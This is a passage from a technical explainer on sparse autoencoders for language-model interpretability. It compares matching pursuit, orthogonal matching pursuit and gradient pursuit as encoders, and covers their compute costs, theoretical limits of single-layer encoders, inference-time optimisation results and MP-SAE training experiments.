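3. Pick the atom with the largest score, without taking absolute values. Let S contain this atom and all atoms with non-zero coefficients.
4. Let g_S be the list of scores with every entry outside S set to zero.
5. Compute v = Dg_S, which is how the reconstruction changes if the coefficients change by g_S.
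6. Compute the step size s = ⟨r, v⟩ / ‖v‖².
7. Add s times g_S to the coefficients, then set any negative coefficient to zero.
8. Set r = x − b − Dz and go back to step 2, unless the number of steps has reached its limit.

The original version takes absolute values in step 3 and leaves negative coefficients alone in step 7.

The derivative of ½‖r‖² with respect to the coefficient zⱼ is −⟨r, aⱼ⟩, so the scores from step 2 already give the direction of steepest descent without extra computation. The step size in step 6 reduces the error as much as possible along that direction. It comes from the same calculation as MP's coefficient, with the combination v in place of a single atom.

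In the example, the first step picks d₁ with a score of 2.6, so v = 2.6d₁, the step size is 1, and the coefficient becomes 2.6. At the second step, d₂ has the largest score, 0.64, and the score of d₁ is exactly zero. The update therefore changes only the coefficient of d₂ and gives 2.6d₁ + 0.64d₂, the same result as MP, whereas OMP would have returned 2d₁ + d₂. After the first step, the coefficient of d₁ is too large, but lowering it reduces the error only if the coefficient of d₂ rises at the same time. The gradient misses this because each of its components measures the effect of changing one coefficient alone.

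In the third step, the non-negative constraint leads the algorithm to pick d₄, which isn't part of the activation, because the score of d₄ is 0.1728 and that of d₁ is now −0.384. Unlike MP with only positive picks, the algorithm also lowers the coefficient of d₁ to 2.216 in the same step, because d₁ is already in S. The fifth step partly undoes the mistake by reducing the coefficient of d₄ from 0.1728 to 0.102, but a limit of three steps would have left d₄ in the code.

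Setting negative coefficients to zero can also increase the error, because step 6 chooses the best step size for an update without this change. Suppose two atoms have an inner product of 0.9, coefficients of 0 and 0.2, and scores of 0.1 and −0.1. Step 6 changes the coefficients to 1 and −0.8, and step 7 then sets the second to zero. After both steps, the residual energy has risen from 0.2 to 0.64. Shortening the step so that the second coefficient just reaches zero would instead lower the energy to 0.128.

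### Conjugate gradients and the cost of each method

Blumensath and Davies also give a version that comes closer to OMP. It corrects the gradient so that the new step doesn't undo the progress of the previous one. If p is the previous direction and q = Dp, the new direction is:

g_S + βp, where β = −⟨q, Dg_S⟩ / ‖q‖²

At the second step of the example, the direction is −0.384 for d₁ and 0.64 for d₂, and the step size is 1.5625. The coefficients therefore change by −0.6 and 1, reaching exactly 2 and 1. With more atoms, the result is only approximate, because each new atom adds a dimension to the problem and an exact refit would have to correct for all previous directions. Making that correction reproduces OMP and takes about as much computation as a QR factorisation.

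In tests on random dictionaries of 256 atoms in 128 dimensions, MP found the right atoms in 90% of trials only when the signal contained fewer than 20. Approximate conjugate gradient pursuit reached the same rate with up to 28 atoms, and OMP did better still. For signals made of 12 atoms, gradient pursuit took slightly more than 12 steps to remove the error, while MP took nearly 100. Both gradient methods did worse when forced to pick a new atom at every step, so an implementation should let them select the same atom again.

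The table compares the methods for 85 steps at 2,304 dimensions and 32,768 atoms, leaving out the one-off cost of the Gram matrix.

| Method | Operations per token | Equivalent encoder passes |
|---|---|---|
| MP | 12.8 billion | 85 |
| MP with the Gram matrix | 162 million | 1.1 |
| OMP with Cholesky updates | 12.9 billion | 85 |
| Batch-OMP | 397 million | 2.6 |
| Gradient pursuit, using only chosen atoms in steps 5 and 8 | 12.9 billion | 85 |
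| Gradient pursuit, using the full dictionary in steps 5 and 8 | 38.5 billion | 255 |

Google DeepMind's pseudocode corresponds to the last row. It does about three times as many operations as OMP, so any speedup comes from using operations that GPUs handle well. Extra gradient steps between picks improve the results and take under a million operations each if the code uses only the chosen atoms. Blumensath and Davies found that several steps per pick brought the results closer to OMP's, although one conjugate step did better than two gradient steps.

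### Coding errors to check for

Most of these errors produce a plausible sparse code, so they are easy to miss.

- **Losing the sign or overwriting a coefficient.** The MP pseudocode discussed earlier does both. In OMP, overwriting is correct because the refit computes every coefficient afresh.
- **Mixing the two selection rules.** If OMP picks by absolute value but refits with non-negative coefficients, it can pick an atom with a negative score, give it a coefficient of zero, and pick it again forever.
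- **Multiplying entry by entry.** Google DeepMind's gradient-pursuit pseudocode writes the reconstruction as `weights * dictionary`. In Python array libraries this is an entry-by-entry product, and the code needs a matrix product.
- **Refitting in low precision.** Two atoms with a cosine of 0.999 leave 1 − ‖w‖² at about 0.002, which is as small as the rounding error of the 16-bit format bfloat16 near 1. Mendoza-Smith uses bfloat16 for most of the calculation but solves the triangular systems in 32 bits.

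Running the four-atom example for three steps catches several of these. On real activations, every atom with a positive coefficient should have a score close to zero after each OMP refit.

### Available software

For a few thousand activations, scikit-learn's `OrthogonalMatchingPursuit` is the easiest choice. It runs on the CPU, updates a Cholesky factorisation and can use a precomputed Gram matrix, but it allows negative coefficients. Setting `fit_intercept=False` is necessary to stop it from also fitting a constant that it adds to every entry of the activation. Lubonja and colleagues have published their batched version, which has a similar interface and runs on GPUs through PyTorch.

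SAELens, a library for training and analysing SAEs, has included matching-pursuit SAEs since version 6.26.0. Its encoder stops when the residual reaches a chosen size or after a chosen number of steps, and by default also when it keeps picking the same latents. Atoms have length 1 at the start of training but aren't held to that length, so their lengths need checking before the dictionary is used with another pursuit method.

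Overcomplete, a PyTorch library from the Kempner Institute at Harvard, is mainly for vision models. It offers both algorithms as SAE encoders, documented in *Matching Pursuit SAE (MpSAE)* and *Orthogonal Matching Pursuit SAE (OMPSAE)*. The orthogonal version refits with non-negative least squares after selecting each atom, using 10 iterations of an approximate solver by default. Both versions take only one step unless the user sets `k`, and both return the residual before the code. Both can hide atoms at random during training, so users of this option should switch the model to evaluation mode before decomposing activations.

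## Replacing a trained autoencoder's encoder with pursuit

An SAE's dictionary works without its encoder, so anyone with a trained SAE can try pursuit without further training. Inference-time optimisation (ITO) keeps the decoder, discards the encoder and solves for the code of each activation separately. Google DeepMind tried this in 2024 with gradient pursuit as the solver. ITO usually lowers the reconstruction error, but whether the new codes describe the activations more faithfully depends mostly on the dictionary, which ITO doesn't change.

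### The procedure

1. Take the atoms and the bias b from the SAE's decoder. Remove dead atoms and scale the others to length 1.
2. Prepare each activation in the same way as in the SAE's training, and subtract b.
3. Run non-negative OMP or gradient pursuit until the code has the chosen number of atoms.
4. Compute the reconstruction x̂ = Dz + b.
5. Run the original encoder on the same activations and compare the two errors at the same L0.

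Pursuit can use the same dictionary at any L0, whereas changing a ReLU encoder's L0 means training another SAE with a different penalty.

Comparing the two methods at the same L0 can exaggerate pursuit's advantage. Google DeepMind notes that SAEs often have many tiny coefficients that hardly affect the reconstruction but still count towards L0. Gradient pursuit tends to give an atom a sizeable coefficient or none. If an encoder uses 40 atoms and 15 of them contribute almost nothing, a pursuit with 40 atoms has 15 more useful ones. It therefore helps to also compare the pursuit with the encoder's code after removing the smallest coefficients.

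The atoms' labels also need checking, because they are based on the texts where the encoder activated each atom, and pursuit may activate the same atom on different texts.

### Why a single-layer encoder leaves a gap

The four-atom example showed that no set of encoder rows gives the right scores for every combination of atoms. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt proved in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that the cut-off at zero can't repair the wrong scores.

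Their argument assumes a dictionary of n atoms in d dimensions, with n larger than d, where any one or two atoms can be active. Once b is subtracted, an activation with code z is Dz, so the encoder's scores are Wz, where W = ED is an n × n matrix. A perfect encoder would satisfy ReLU(Wz) = z for every allowed code z.

If only atom j is active, with a coefficient of 1, the scores are the jth column of W. The score of atom j must be 1, and every other score must be zero or negative so that ReLU removes it. Now let atoms i and j both be active with coefficients of 1. The score of atom i is:

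Wᵢᵢ + Wᵢⱼ = 1 + Wᵢⱼ

This must equal 1, so Wᵢⱼ is zero. The same holds for every pair, which makes W the identity matrix, with rank n. But W is the product of an n × d matrix and a d × n matrix, so its rank is at most d, and therefore no such encoder exists.

The cut-off can set a negative false score to zero when the atom is absent, but when the atom is present, the false score reduces its coefficient. In the earlier example, the encoder row for d₁, (1, −0.75, 0), gives d₄ a score of −0.45. ReLU sets this to zero when d₄ is active alone, but for the activation d₁ + d₄ the row returns 0.55 for d₁ instead of 1. MP gets both coefficients right because d₁ and d₄ are perpendicular.

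An adjustable offset for each atom doesn't help, because comparing one active atom with two still forces Wᵢⱼ to be zero. A TopK encoder can't return every code exactly either. It outputs the scores it selects without changing them, so the same equations apply if the coefficients can vary.

The theorem is a worst-case result, showing that the encoder gets some codes wrong but not how many or by how much. As O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge, earlier results show that a single-layer encoder can find the right atoms with high probability when the codes are random and its weights start close to the true dictionary. The theorem also compares the encoder with an ideal solver. Pursuit makes mistakes too, so replacing the encoder with it may close only part of the gap to that solver.

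O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on typical codes by training encoders directly on the true codes of artificial activations, with 16 features in eight dimensions and three active at a time. They scored each encoder by matching its outputs one to one with the true coefficients and averaging the absolute correlations. An encoder with a hidden layer of 1,024 units scored about 0.1 higher than a single-layer one. The difference was slightly larger with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions and 20 active at a time.

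*Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) extended the argument to noisy activations. In its model, each feature is either present or absent, and the task is to find the probability that it is present, given the activation. If the feature's atom partly overlaps with any other atom, no function of a single weighted sum of the activation's entries can give the right probability for every activation, because evidence for one feature counts for less once another feature accounts for it. Statisticians call this explaining away. A pursuit does a crude form of it by subtracting an atom's contribution before scoring the rest. The proposition covers ReLU encoders and several others that compare each score with a fixed threshold, but not TopK encoders, which compare the scores with each other.

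### How much error pursuit removes

Google DeepMind found that ITO generally recovered significantly more of the loss than the original encoders at the same L0 on a one-layer language model. Mendoza-Smith measured the difference in 2026, mostly on Expander SAEs. In these TopK SAEs, each atom has only a few non-zero entries, at positions chosen at random before training, and the atoms also serve as the encoder's rows. The test used activations from layer 3 of the small language model Pythia-70M, with 4,096 atoms in 512 dimensions, and kept each trained decoder fixed.

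OMP's error was 15 to 25% lower than the trained encoder's for every type of decoder and every L0 tested. The error is the length of the residual divided by the length of the activation. The table gives the results for one training run at an L0 of 64.

| Non-zero entries per atom | Encoder's error | OMP's error | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.533 | 0.452 | 15% |
| 50 | 0.485 | 0.390 | 20% |
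| 200 | 0.415 | 0.344 | 17% |
| 512 (ordinary SAE) | 0.343 | 0.270 | 21% |

These are ratios of lengths, so the reductions in squared error are larger. For the ordinary SAE, the unexplained energy falls from about 12% to 7%. The last row is the most relevant to other SAEs, because the ordinary SAE had a separately trained encoder and OMP still improved on it as much as on the others. The comparison favours OMP in one respect, because its least-squares refit allowed negative coefficients, which the trained encoders never produced.

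Most of the improvement comes from scoring the atoms again after each pick. In a GPU test with seven non-zero entries per atom, the encoder's error was 0.570. Picking all 64 atoms at once by their inner products and then refitting the coefficients lowered it to 0.546. Picking them one at a time lowered it to 0.458. Picking all the atoms at once and refitting therefore gives only about a fifth of the gain, so it is a poor substitute for the full pursuit, although it is much faster.

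#### Other solvers

Mendoza-Smith also tried two solvers that can drop an atom after choosing it, which OMP can't do. Normalised iterative hard thresholding (NIHT) takes a gradient step on all the coefficients and then keeps the k largest. CoSaMP adds a batch of promising atoms, refits, and cuts the list back to k. Both usually do well on artificial problems where the signal is an exact combination of k atoms. On the Expander SAEs, both beat the encoder but neither matched OMP. Mendoza-Smith's explanation is that activations aren't exact combinations of k atoms, and that choosing one atom at a time seems to work better in that case.

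That test didn't include FISTA, which Choi and colleagues used to solve the penalised problem. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) argue that FISTA suits interpretability better than MP. FISTA adjusts every coefficient at each iteration, so an atom can enter the code and leave it again. Its code is also defined as the minimum of a stated objective, and that minimum is normally unique, whereas MP's code is defined only by the sequence of picks that produced it.

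These objections are weaker against OMP, because its refit corrects the coefficients. FISTA's answer is well defined, but it has the lasso's shrinkage and occasionally includes distractors. The NIHT and CoSaMP results suggest that being able to drop atoms doesn't guarantee a better code in practice.

FISTA also takes a lot of computation. Each iteration multiplies by the dictionary twice, which takes about 302 million operations with 32,768 atoms in 2,304 dimensions. Barin-Pacela and colleagues say 100 to 300 iterations are typical, which comes to 30 to 91 billion operations. MP takes 12.8 billion for 85 steps, even without the Gram matrix.

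The compute measured for pursuit encoding depends heavily on the implementation. On Pythia-160M activations, Choi and colleagues found that matching pursuit used about 20 times as much compute as a TopK encoder with 3,072 atoms, and 84 times as much with 12,288. Their own FISTA-based method used about as much compute as matching pursuit with 3,072 atoms, but only about a quarter as much with 12,288. The compute for their matching pursuit rose about three and a half times each time the number of atoms doubled. It should only double in an implementation that reads one row of the Gram matrix at each step.

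#### Effects on the model's predictions

Reducing the reconstruction error helps only if the reduction is in directions that the model uses, so Mendoza-Smith also inserted the reconstructions into two larger models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-1B, at layer 12. The Expander SAEs had 16,384 atoms in 2,048 dimensions. The ordinary SAEs in this test had only 240 or 816 atoms, each size chosen to match the number of decoder values in one of the Expander SAEs. The table shows the share of the loss recovered at an L0 of 64.

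| Decoder | Qwen, encoder | Qwen, OMP | Llama, encoder | Llama, OMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expander, 7 entries per atom | 0.828 | 0.901 | 0.608 | 0.726 |
| Expander, 30 entries | 0.894 | 0.914 | 0.707 | 0.765 |
| Expander, 102 entries | 0.919 | 0.933 | 0.758 | 0.798 |
| Ordinary, 240 atoms | 0.906 | 0.909 | 0.767 | 0.772 |
| Ordinary, 816 atoms | 0.945 | 0.952 | 0.873 | 0.880 |

OMP helped the Expander SAEs considerably but barely helped the ordinary ones. This is consistent with the theory. The ordinary SAEs had fewer atoms than dimensions, so the rank argument doesn't apply to them, and a linear encoder can in principle return every code exactly if the atoms are independent. The small gains are therefore weak evidence about ordinary SAEs with many more atoms than dimensions, which are the usual kind. The only OMP result here for that kind is the reduction in error on Pythia-70M.

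#### The error that remains

In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels and colleagues (2024) split an SAE's error into a part that a linear map can predict from the activation and a remainder, which they called nonlinear error. Replacing the encoder with a better solver, gradient pursuit, at the same L0 reduced the nonlinear error only very slightly. Predicting it from the outputs of SAEs at earlier layers reduced it more. The nonlinear error must therefore come mostly from something other than the encoder, such as structure that no small set of the dictionary's atoms can represent.

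This fits Mendoza-Smith's results better than it may seem to. OMP shortened the ordinary SAE's error vector by about a fifth, but the remaining error was still 27% as long as the activation. A perfect solver might do better than OMP with the same 64 atoms per activation, but nobody can compute the optimum at this size, so the possible gain is unknown.

### Judging a dictionary apart from its encoder

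An SAE's error depends on both its dictionary and its encoder. Running the same pursuit on two dictionaries at the same L0 compares them without the effect of their encoders. Google DeepMind used ITO mainly to make this comparison, since some applications, such as steering a model by adding an atom to its activations, need only the dictionary.

The team ran gradient pursuit over a range of L0 values on the dictionaries of several SAEs for the one-layer model, each trained with a different L1 penalty. The dictionary from the SAE with an L0 of 99 recovered the most loss, even at low L0, where it beat dictionaries from SAEs trained to be that sparse. The team saw similar results in larger models and elsewhere in the network.

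To check that this result wasn't specific to gradient pursuit, the team also used the original encoders and kept only the largest coefficients. With 20 atoms per activation, an SAE trained at an L0 of about 100 again recovered more loss than one trained at an L0 of 20. They suggested training at a higher L0 than seems best for interpretability and using fewer atoms afterwards.

The result is surprising, because training at an L0 of 20 should adapt the dictionary to codes with 20 atoms. In the toy experiment from *Sparse but Wrong*, an SAE did adapt, by mixing features. The L1 penalty may explain the difference. Google DeepMind's sparser SAEs had stronger penalties, which also shrink the coefficients more and may have harmed the dictionary in ways that a TopK SAE avoids. The experiment can't separate the effect of the penalty from that of L0, so the 99 figure shouldn't guide the training of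 current SAEs. But both experiments are reasons to avoid training at a very low L0.

Google DeepMind also ran the pursuit on a random dictionary with the same number of atoms, and the results were very poor. A random dictionary is a useful baseline for any use of ITO, because a strong solver can achieve some fit with almost any large dictionary. A trained dictionary should beat a random one by a wide margin before its atoms are worth studying.

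Mendoza-Smith's results on Llama show how much an encoder can distort a comparison. With the trained encoders, the ordinary SAE with 240 atoms beat the Expander SAE with 30 entries per atom by 0.060 in loss recovered. When OMP replaced both encoders, the gap shrank to 0.007, so the two dictionaries were almost equally good at this L0, and the Expander SAE's encoder had caused most of the original gap. For the larger pair, the gap shrank only from 0.115 to 0.082, so most of it came from the dictionaries.

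### Whether pursuit and the encoder agree

Google DeepMind compared an SAE's encoder with gradient pursuit, both at an L0 of about 40, and found that they typically chose different atoms as well as different coefficients. For one interpretable atom, picked arbitrarily, the team plotted the coefficient from each method over many activations. The two coefficients were highly correlated when the atom was strongly active but barely correlated when it was weakly active.

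There are at least two possible explanations. Weak activations may be mostly noise, so the methods wouldn't be expected to agree, or they may be real but detected differently by each method. The team couldn't tell which, and a plot for one atom is limited evidence about a whole dictionary. Still, it suggests that conclusions based on strongly active atoms are safer, and that a weak activation found by only one method needs other evidence.

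When the team inspected a few features by hand, ITO's activations looked no less interpretable than the encoder's. The team still advised against using ITO as a drop-in replacement for the encoder without a more detailed study of interpretability.

O'Neill and colleagues addressed the concern that a more powerful encoder would find features that people can't interpret. They trained three models on layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, each with 16,896 atoms: an ordinary SAE, one whose encoder had a hidden layer, and one that found its codes with an iterative solver called the locally competitive algorithm. GPT-4o wrote an explanation for each of 500 features per model, based on the tokens that activated the feature most strongly. A second copy of GPT-4o then used the explanation to judge new examples. The median score was about 0.6 for the ordinary SAE and the iterative solver, and 0.83 for the encoder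 with a hidden layer.

More computation in the encoder therefore didn't make the features less interpretable. But each model learned its own dictionary, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when pursuit replaces the encoder of an existing SAE. The test also used only each feature's strongest activations, where Google DeepMind had found that the choice of method matters least.

### Why lower error may not recover the features

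Only artificial activations have known features to check a code against. O'Neill and colleagues tested ITO on artificial data with 16 features in eight dimensions, using a gradient-based solver for the L1-penalised problem instead of a pursuit. When they supplied the true dictionary, ITO's codes correlated better with the true coefficients than either encoder's codes did. When the models also had to learn the dictionary, ITO scored about the same as the ordinary SAE, and classical sparse coding, which learned its own dictionary with an iterative solver, scored over 10% higher. Half of the true coefficients were negative, so they resemble SAE codes only loosely.

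Barin-Pacela and colleagues investigated this more thoroughly, using artificial activations that contained between 50 and 10,000 features, usually with 10 active at a time and coefficients between 0 and 1. They trained several types of SAE on 5,000 activations, froze the decoders and replaced the encoders with FISTA. They tested the codes on combinations of features seen in training and on new ones.

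For most SAEs, the correlation with the true coefficients was between about 0.15 and 0.4, whether the codes came from the encoder or from FISTA. Starting FISTA from the encoder's code instead of from zero made no difference once it had converged. With the true dictionary, FISTA's codes reached a correlation of about 0.95, so the low correlations were due to features missing from the SAEs' dictionaries, not to the solver.

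The atoms had the right lengths but the wrong directions. With 5,000 features, the average cosine between a learned atom and the closest true direction was only about 0.2 to 0.35. A TopK SAE activated about 10 atoms, the correct number, but only 3% of them were right. Refitting their coefficients by least squares lowered the correlation further, because even the best coefficients for the wrong atoms describe the wrong features.

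FISTA's results depend somewhat on its penalty. The main comparison used a penalty 1,000 times as strong as the one in SAE training, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tried a wide range of values. With 5,000 features, the best value raised the correlation for some SAEs from about 0.25 to 0.4, which is still well below 0.95.

In the largest of these tests, the SAEs also had little training data. With 5,000 training activations and 10 of 5,000 features active in each, a typical feature appeared only about 10 times, far less often than in the training data of real SAEs. But with 100 features, ReLU SAEs stayed at a correlation of about 0.35 to 0.45 even with 100,000 training activations, so scarce data can't fully explain the low correlations. The results for TopK SAEs at this size are inconsistent. Their correlation was about 0.4 on familiar combinations in one experiment and 0.87 on new ones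 in another.

A small example shows how a better solver can lower the error without improving the description. Suppose the network has two perpendicular features, f₁ = (1, 0) and f₂ = (0, 1), and an SAE has learned these two atoms:

a = (0.8, 0.6)

b = (0, 1)

The atom b matches f₂, but a mixes the two features. If the activation is f₁ alone, the best code using only a has a coefficient of 0.8 and an error energy of 0.36. OMP then adds b and returns 1.25a − 0.75b, which has no error but is more misleading, because b stands for f₂, which is absent. Any solver that reconstructs the activation exactly from these atoms would return the same code. Requiring non-negative coefficients would leave b out, but the code would still contain only the mixed atom a.

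This explains how both results can hold. Mendoza-Smith measured reconstruction, which a better solver can improve with any dictionary whose atoms overlap. Barin-Pacela and colleagues measured whether the codes matched known features, and no solver can make them match if the atoms point in the wrong directions. In the earlier experiment by Choi and colleagues, too, solving for the codes again brought them closer to the true codes only when the SAE had learned the true dictionary.

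Alternating between solving for the codes and updating the atoms can improve a poor dictionary. In one of the tests by Barin-Pacela and colleagues with 100 features, FISTA on a TopK SAE's dictionary started at a correlation of 0.87, and this procedure raised it to 0.94 within five rounds. From a random dictionary, the same procedure started at 0.30 and took about 50 rounds to catch up. With 5,000 or more features, starting from the SAE's dictionary no longer helped, and neither start led to a good dictionary.

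The evidence from real language models is mixed. Vafaii and colleagues describe 2026 experiments in which Sun and colleagues refined SAE codes with extra steps of ISTA, a slower relative of FISTA. The refinement improved reconstruction but hardly changed how well probes could detect concepts from the codes of BatchTopK SAEs, a TopK variant in which the number of atoms can differ between activations. With standard SAEs on Pythia models, it also left more latents dead. On Pythia-160M, however, it made probes more selective and improved the results of interventions, which change a latent and measure the effect on the model.

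The gains on Pythia-160M suggest that some real dictionaries are good enough for a better solver to help, so ITO is worth testing on the task at hand instead of relying on its error. Vafaii and colleagues also point out that the encoder and the dictionary affect each other during training. The dictionary limits which codes are possible, and wrong codes produce wrong updates to the atoms. Replacing the encoder after training cannot prevent this, which is one reason to use pursuit during training.

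## Training a dictionary with matching pursuit as the encoder

A matching pursuit SAE, or MP-SAE, runs MP throughout training and learns its atoms from the codes that MP finds, so it has no one-pass encoder whose mistakes could distort the dictionary. Costa and colleagues introduced the design in *From Flat to Hierarchical* (NeurIPS 2025) and tested it on handwritten digits in a companion paper. They found that MP-SAEs reconstruct activations better than other SAEs with the same number of atoms. They also argue that MP-SAEs recover concepts arranged in a hierarchy, but the evidence for this is much weaker.

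### The loop as an encoder

An ordinary SAE learns an encoder matrix E and a dictionary D, while an MP-SAE learns only D. Its encoder is the MP loop unrolled into a series of identical layers, each of which performs one MP step with D. Using the same weights for encoding and decoding (tied weights) roughly halves the number of parameters.

The training loss is squared error, with no penalty on the coefficients because the number of steps already limits L0. As *SynthSAEBench* points out, this loss equals the squared length of the residual after the last step, because MP's reconstruction and residual always add up to the activation.

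The loop can end after a fixed number of steps, when the residual is small enough, or when a step adds no new atom. In its synthetic experiment, *From Flat to Hierarchical* stopped the loop once the residual's length fell below 0.05 or the support stopped changing. The support check prevents an endless loop when the dictionary can't reduce the residual further.

Stopping when the support stops changing can also end the loop too early. For the activation 2d₁ + d₂ + 0.1d₃ from the four-atom example, MP picks d₁, then d₂, then d₁ again to correct its coefficient. The third pick adds no new atom, so the loop ends before MP finds d₃ or wrongly picks d₄.

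### How gradients reach the atoms

Picking an atom is a discrete choice with no useful gradient, because a small change to the dictionary usually leaves the same atom selected. Training therefore treats the picks as fixed and differentiates the rest of the loop, which consists of inner products and subtractions. *Shaped SAEs* (Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow, 2026) describes the same treatment for a related one-pass SAE, in which gradients reach only the selected atoms.

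For the last atom picked, a, with length 1 and coefficient c, the gradient is simple:

gradient of ‖r‖² with respect to a = −2cr

Here r is the final residual, the part of the activation that the reconstruction still lacks. If c is positive, a gradient descent step turns the atom towards r. The gradients for earlier atoms have extra terms, because changing an early atom also changes every later residual and coefficient. Choi and colleagues leave these terms out of their own method. They solve for the codes, hold them fixed while updating the dictionary, and then solve again.

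An atom that MP never picks gets no gradient from the reconstruction loss, so it can stay dead. The Kempner Institute therefore strongly recommends an extra loss term for its Overcomplete library. When more than ten atoms have a largest coefficient below 0.01 in a batch, the term lowers the loss for aligning those atoms with the final residuals. This pulls them towards what the dictionary reconstructs poorly. *From Flat to Hierarchical* similarly gave a tiny boost to the scores of inactive atoms in its vision experiments.

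### Hierarchy as the motivation

Many concepts form hierarchies. A dog is an animal, so a network that represents "dog" probably represents "animal" too. Earlier work by Park and colleagues on language models found that a general concept and its more specific versions tend to occupy perpendicular directions, while concepts at the same level can overlap. *From Flat to Hierarchical* calls this conditional orthogonality. If each atom has a level in the hierarchy, the condition is:

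⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩ = 0 whenever aᵢ and aⱼ are on different levels

Atoms on the same level may overlap by any amount. By contrast, the usual argument for SAEs assumes that all atoms are nearly perpendicular.

The argument for MP is that it encourages the dictionary to represent general and specific concepts separately. Subtracting an atom leaves a residual perpendicular to it, so after MP picks "animal", the next atom has to capture something that "animal" doesn't, such as which animal it is.

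Perpendicular levels don't require a sequential encoder, so the argument has a gap. If "animal" and "dog" are perpendicular, neither affects the other's score, and a single pass can compute both scores correctly. Hierarchy does cause feature absorption. "Dog" never occurs without "animal", so an SAE can use one fewer atom by learning a single direction for the two together. The pressure to use few atoms causes this, and MP has the same pressure when the number of steps is limited.

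A second claim is that later steps extract features that no single linear map can, because the residual at each step depends on the earlier picks. In the four-atom example, the coefficient of d₂ is 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ if MP picks d₂ first, but 0.8x₂ if MP has just picked d₁. *From Flat to Hierarchical* suggests that this could explain part of the reconstruction error of ordinary SAEs, and describes its better reconstructions as indirect evidence.

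That evidence is weak because a more flexible encoder can also lower the error by fitting noise. Engels and colleagues found little benefit from gradient pursuit, but their test doesn't rule the claim out. They kept the SAE's dictionary, which may lack features that a dictionary trained with MP would contain.

### A synthetic tree of 20 concepts

*From Flat to Hierarchical* tested recovery on artificial activations built from a tree of 20 concepts. Eleven are parents, and three of these have three children each. Each activation contains exactly one parent. If that parent has children, one of them is also active 60% of the time, so the average L0 is 1.36. The coefficients have a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25.

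All 20 directions start out perpendicular. Mixing each direction with its siblings raises the correlation within a level to 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9, while directions in different levels stay perpendicular. The comparison included Matryoshka SAEs, which learn to reconstruct activations both from the first few atoms and from all of them. This encourages general atoms to come first and is meant to prevent absorption.

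| Correlation within a level | ReLU and BatchTopK | Matryoshka | MP-SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Child atoms absorb their parents | Avoids absorption in some runs, but gives siblings false negative overlaps | Recovers the dictionary and codes exactly |
| 0.3 | Absorption, with some of the true overlaps | Inconsistent, and misses most overlaps | Recovers the codes exactly |
| 0.6 | Some of the true overlaps, mainly between children | Misses the overlaps | Keeps the levels apart, but recovers only some overlaps |
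| 0.9 | Poor, with some similarity between children | Poor | Keeps the levels apart, but uses one child atom per parent |

MP-SAE clearly did best at low correlations. At a correlation of 0.9 it failed because a single atom represented three different children, which would mislead a reader.

The experiment's design limits this result in two ways. First, the space has as many dimensions as there are concepts, so there is no superposition, and a linear encoder could read every concept exactly. The other SAEs therefore failed because of their training objective, not because a single pass was too weak. Second, those SAEs had to meet a target L0 of 1.36, while MP-SAE could take as many steps as it needed to shrink the residual. The experiment can't separate the benefit of sequential selection from the benefit of this looser sparsity limit. Noroozi and colleagues report that, on real language models,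 sequential selection has improved reconstruction but not absorption.

### Reconstruction and overlap in vision models

The larger experiments in *From Flat to Hierarchical* used final-layer activations from the vision models SigLIP, DINOv2, CLIP and ViT. The dictionaries had 25 times as many atoms as the activations had dimensions. Training went through the 1.3 million images of ImageNet 50 times, which comes to about 17 billion activations for DINOv2. On all four models, MP-SAE explained more variance than the other SAEs at a similar L0. Each point on the curves of explained variance against L0 comes from a single trained SAE, so the curves don't show how much results vary between runs.

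Across the whole dictionary, MP-SAE atoms also overlapped more than those of the other SAEs, as measured by the Babel function, the cumulative measure of overlap in Tropp's recovery conditions. But the atoms that MP selected for any one activation overlapped less than those the other SAEs selected. Costa and colleagues found the same pattern on handwritten digits.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* takes this as a sign of conditional orthogonality, but MP would produce much of it with any dictionary. Suppose two atoms have a cosine of 0.99. After MP subtracts one of them, the residual is perpendicular to it, so the other's cosine with that residual is at most 0.14. MP will therefore rarely pick both in a row, whether or not they belong to a hierarchy. Similar atoms then seldom interfere with each other, so training puts little pressure on them to move apart.

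This makes the dictionary depend on its encoder. A one-pass encoder would give high scores to whole groups of similar atoms. The coherence guarantees don't cover a dictionary with such groups, but Costa and colleagues cite a more suitable 2007 theorem by Peotta and Vandergheynst. It shows that MP can still recover the active components if the strong overlaps stay within small groups of atoms.

Choi and colleagues discourage redundant atoms by penalising similar atoms that are active on the same input. This penalty would probably have little effect on an MP-SAE, because its similar atoms are mostly active on different inputs.

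*From Flat to Hierarchical* also measured the effective rank of the codes, which is roughly the number of independent patterns in which atoms occur together. On vision models, the effective rank of MP-SAE's codes kept growing as L0 rose, while that of the other SAEs' codes soon levelled off. The paper interprets this growth as MP discovering more of the structure in the model's representations. In *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) measured an effective rank of 829 for MP codes on CLIP and 45 to 85 for four other SAEs, but they count a lower value as better. A pursuit that fitted noise with different atoms each time would also have a high effective rank, so we can't tell from this measure alone which interpretation is right.

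### Adding atoms after training

An MP-SAE can use more atoms at inference than it did in training. On DINOv2, its error kept falling as it took more steps. TopK SAEs often got worse beyond the L0 they were trained for, because their decoders had adapted to sums of exactly that many atoms. The error of ReLU SAEs levelled off because they had no more active atoms to add.

MP's result follows from the energy split, which guarantees that another step never raises the error when the atoms have length 1. A TopK encoder lacks this guarantee, but running a pursuit on a TopK dictionary provides it, so the advantage comes from how MP encodes and doesn't require a dictionary trained with MP.

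The only language-model test in *From Flat to Hierarchical* was preliminary. It used a four-layer model with about a million parameters, trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The SAEs had four times as many atoms as activation dimensions. They used 100 atoms per activation, except for the ReLU SAE, which averaged about 100. They were trained on activations from the middle of the model for about 200 million tokens.

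The error of the MP-SAE kept falling beyond 100 atoms, while that of the TopK SAE rose sharply. The error of MP-SAEs from early in training levelled off, which is consistent with the guarantee that it never rises. The overlap between atoms followed the same pattern as in the vision models, but the effective rank differed, rising to a peak and then falling as MP began to reuse atoms. Because the model is so small, these results are limited evidence of how MP-SAEs behave on larger ones.

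### Coarse and fine atoms for handwritten digits

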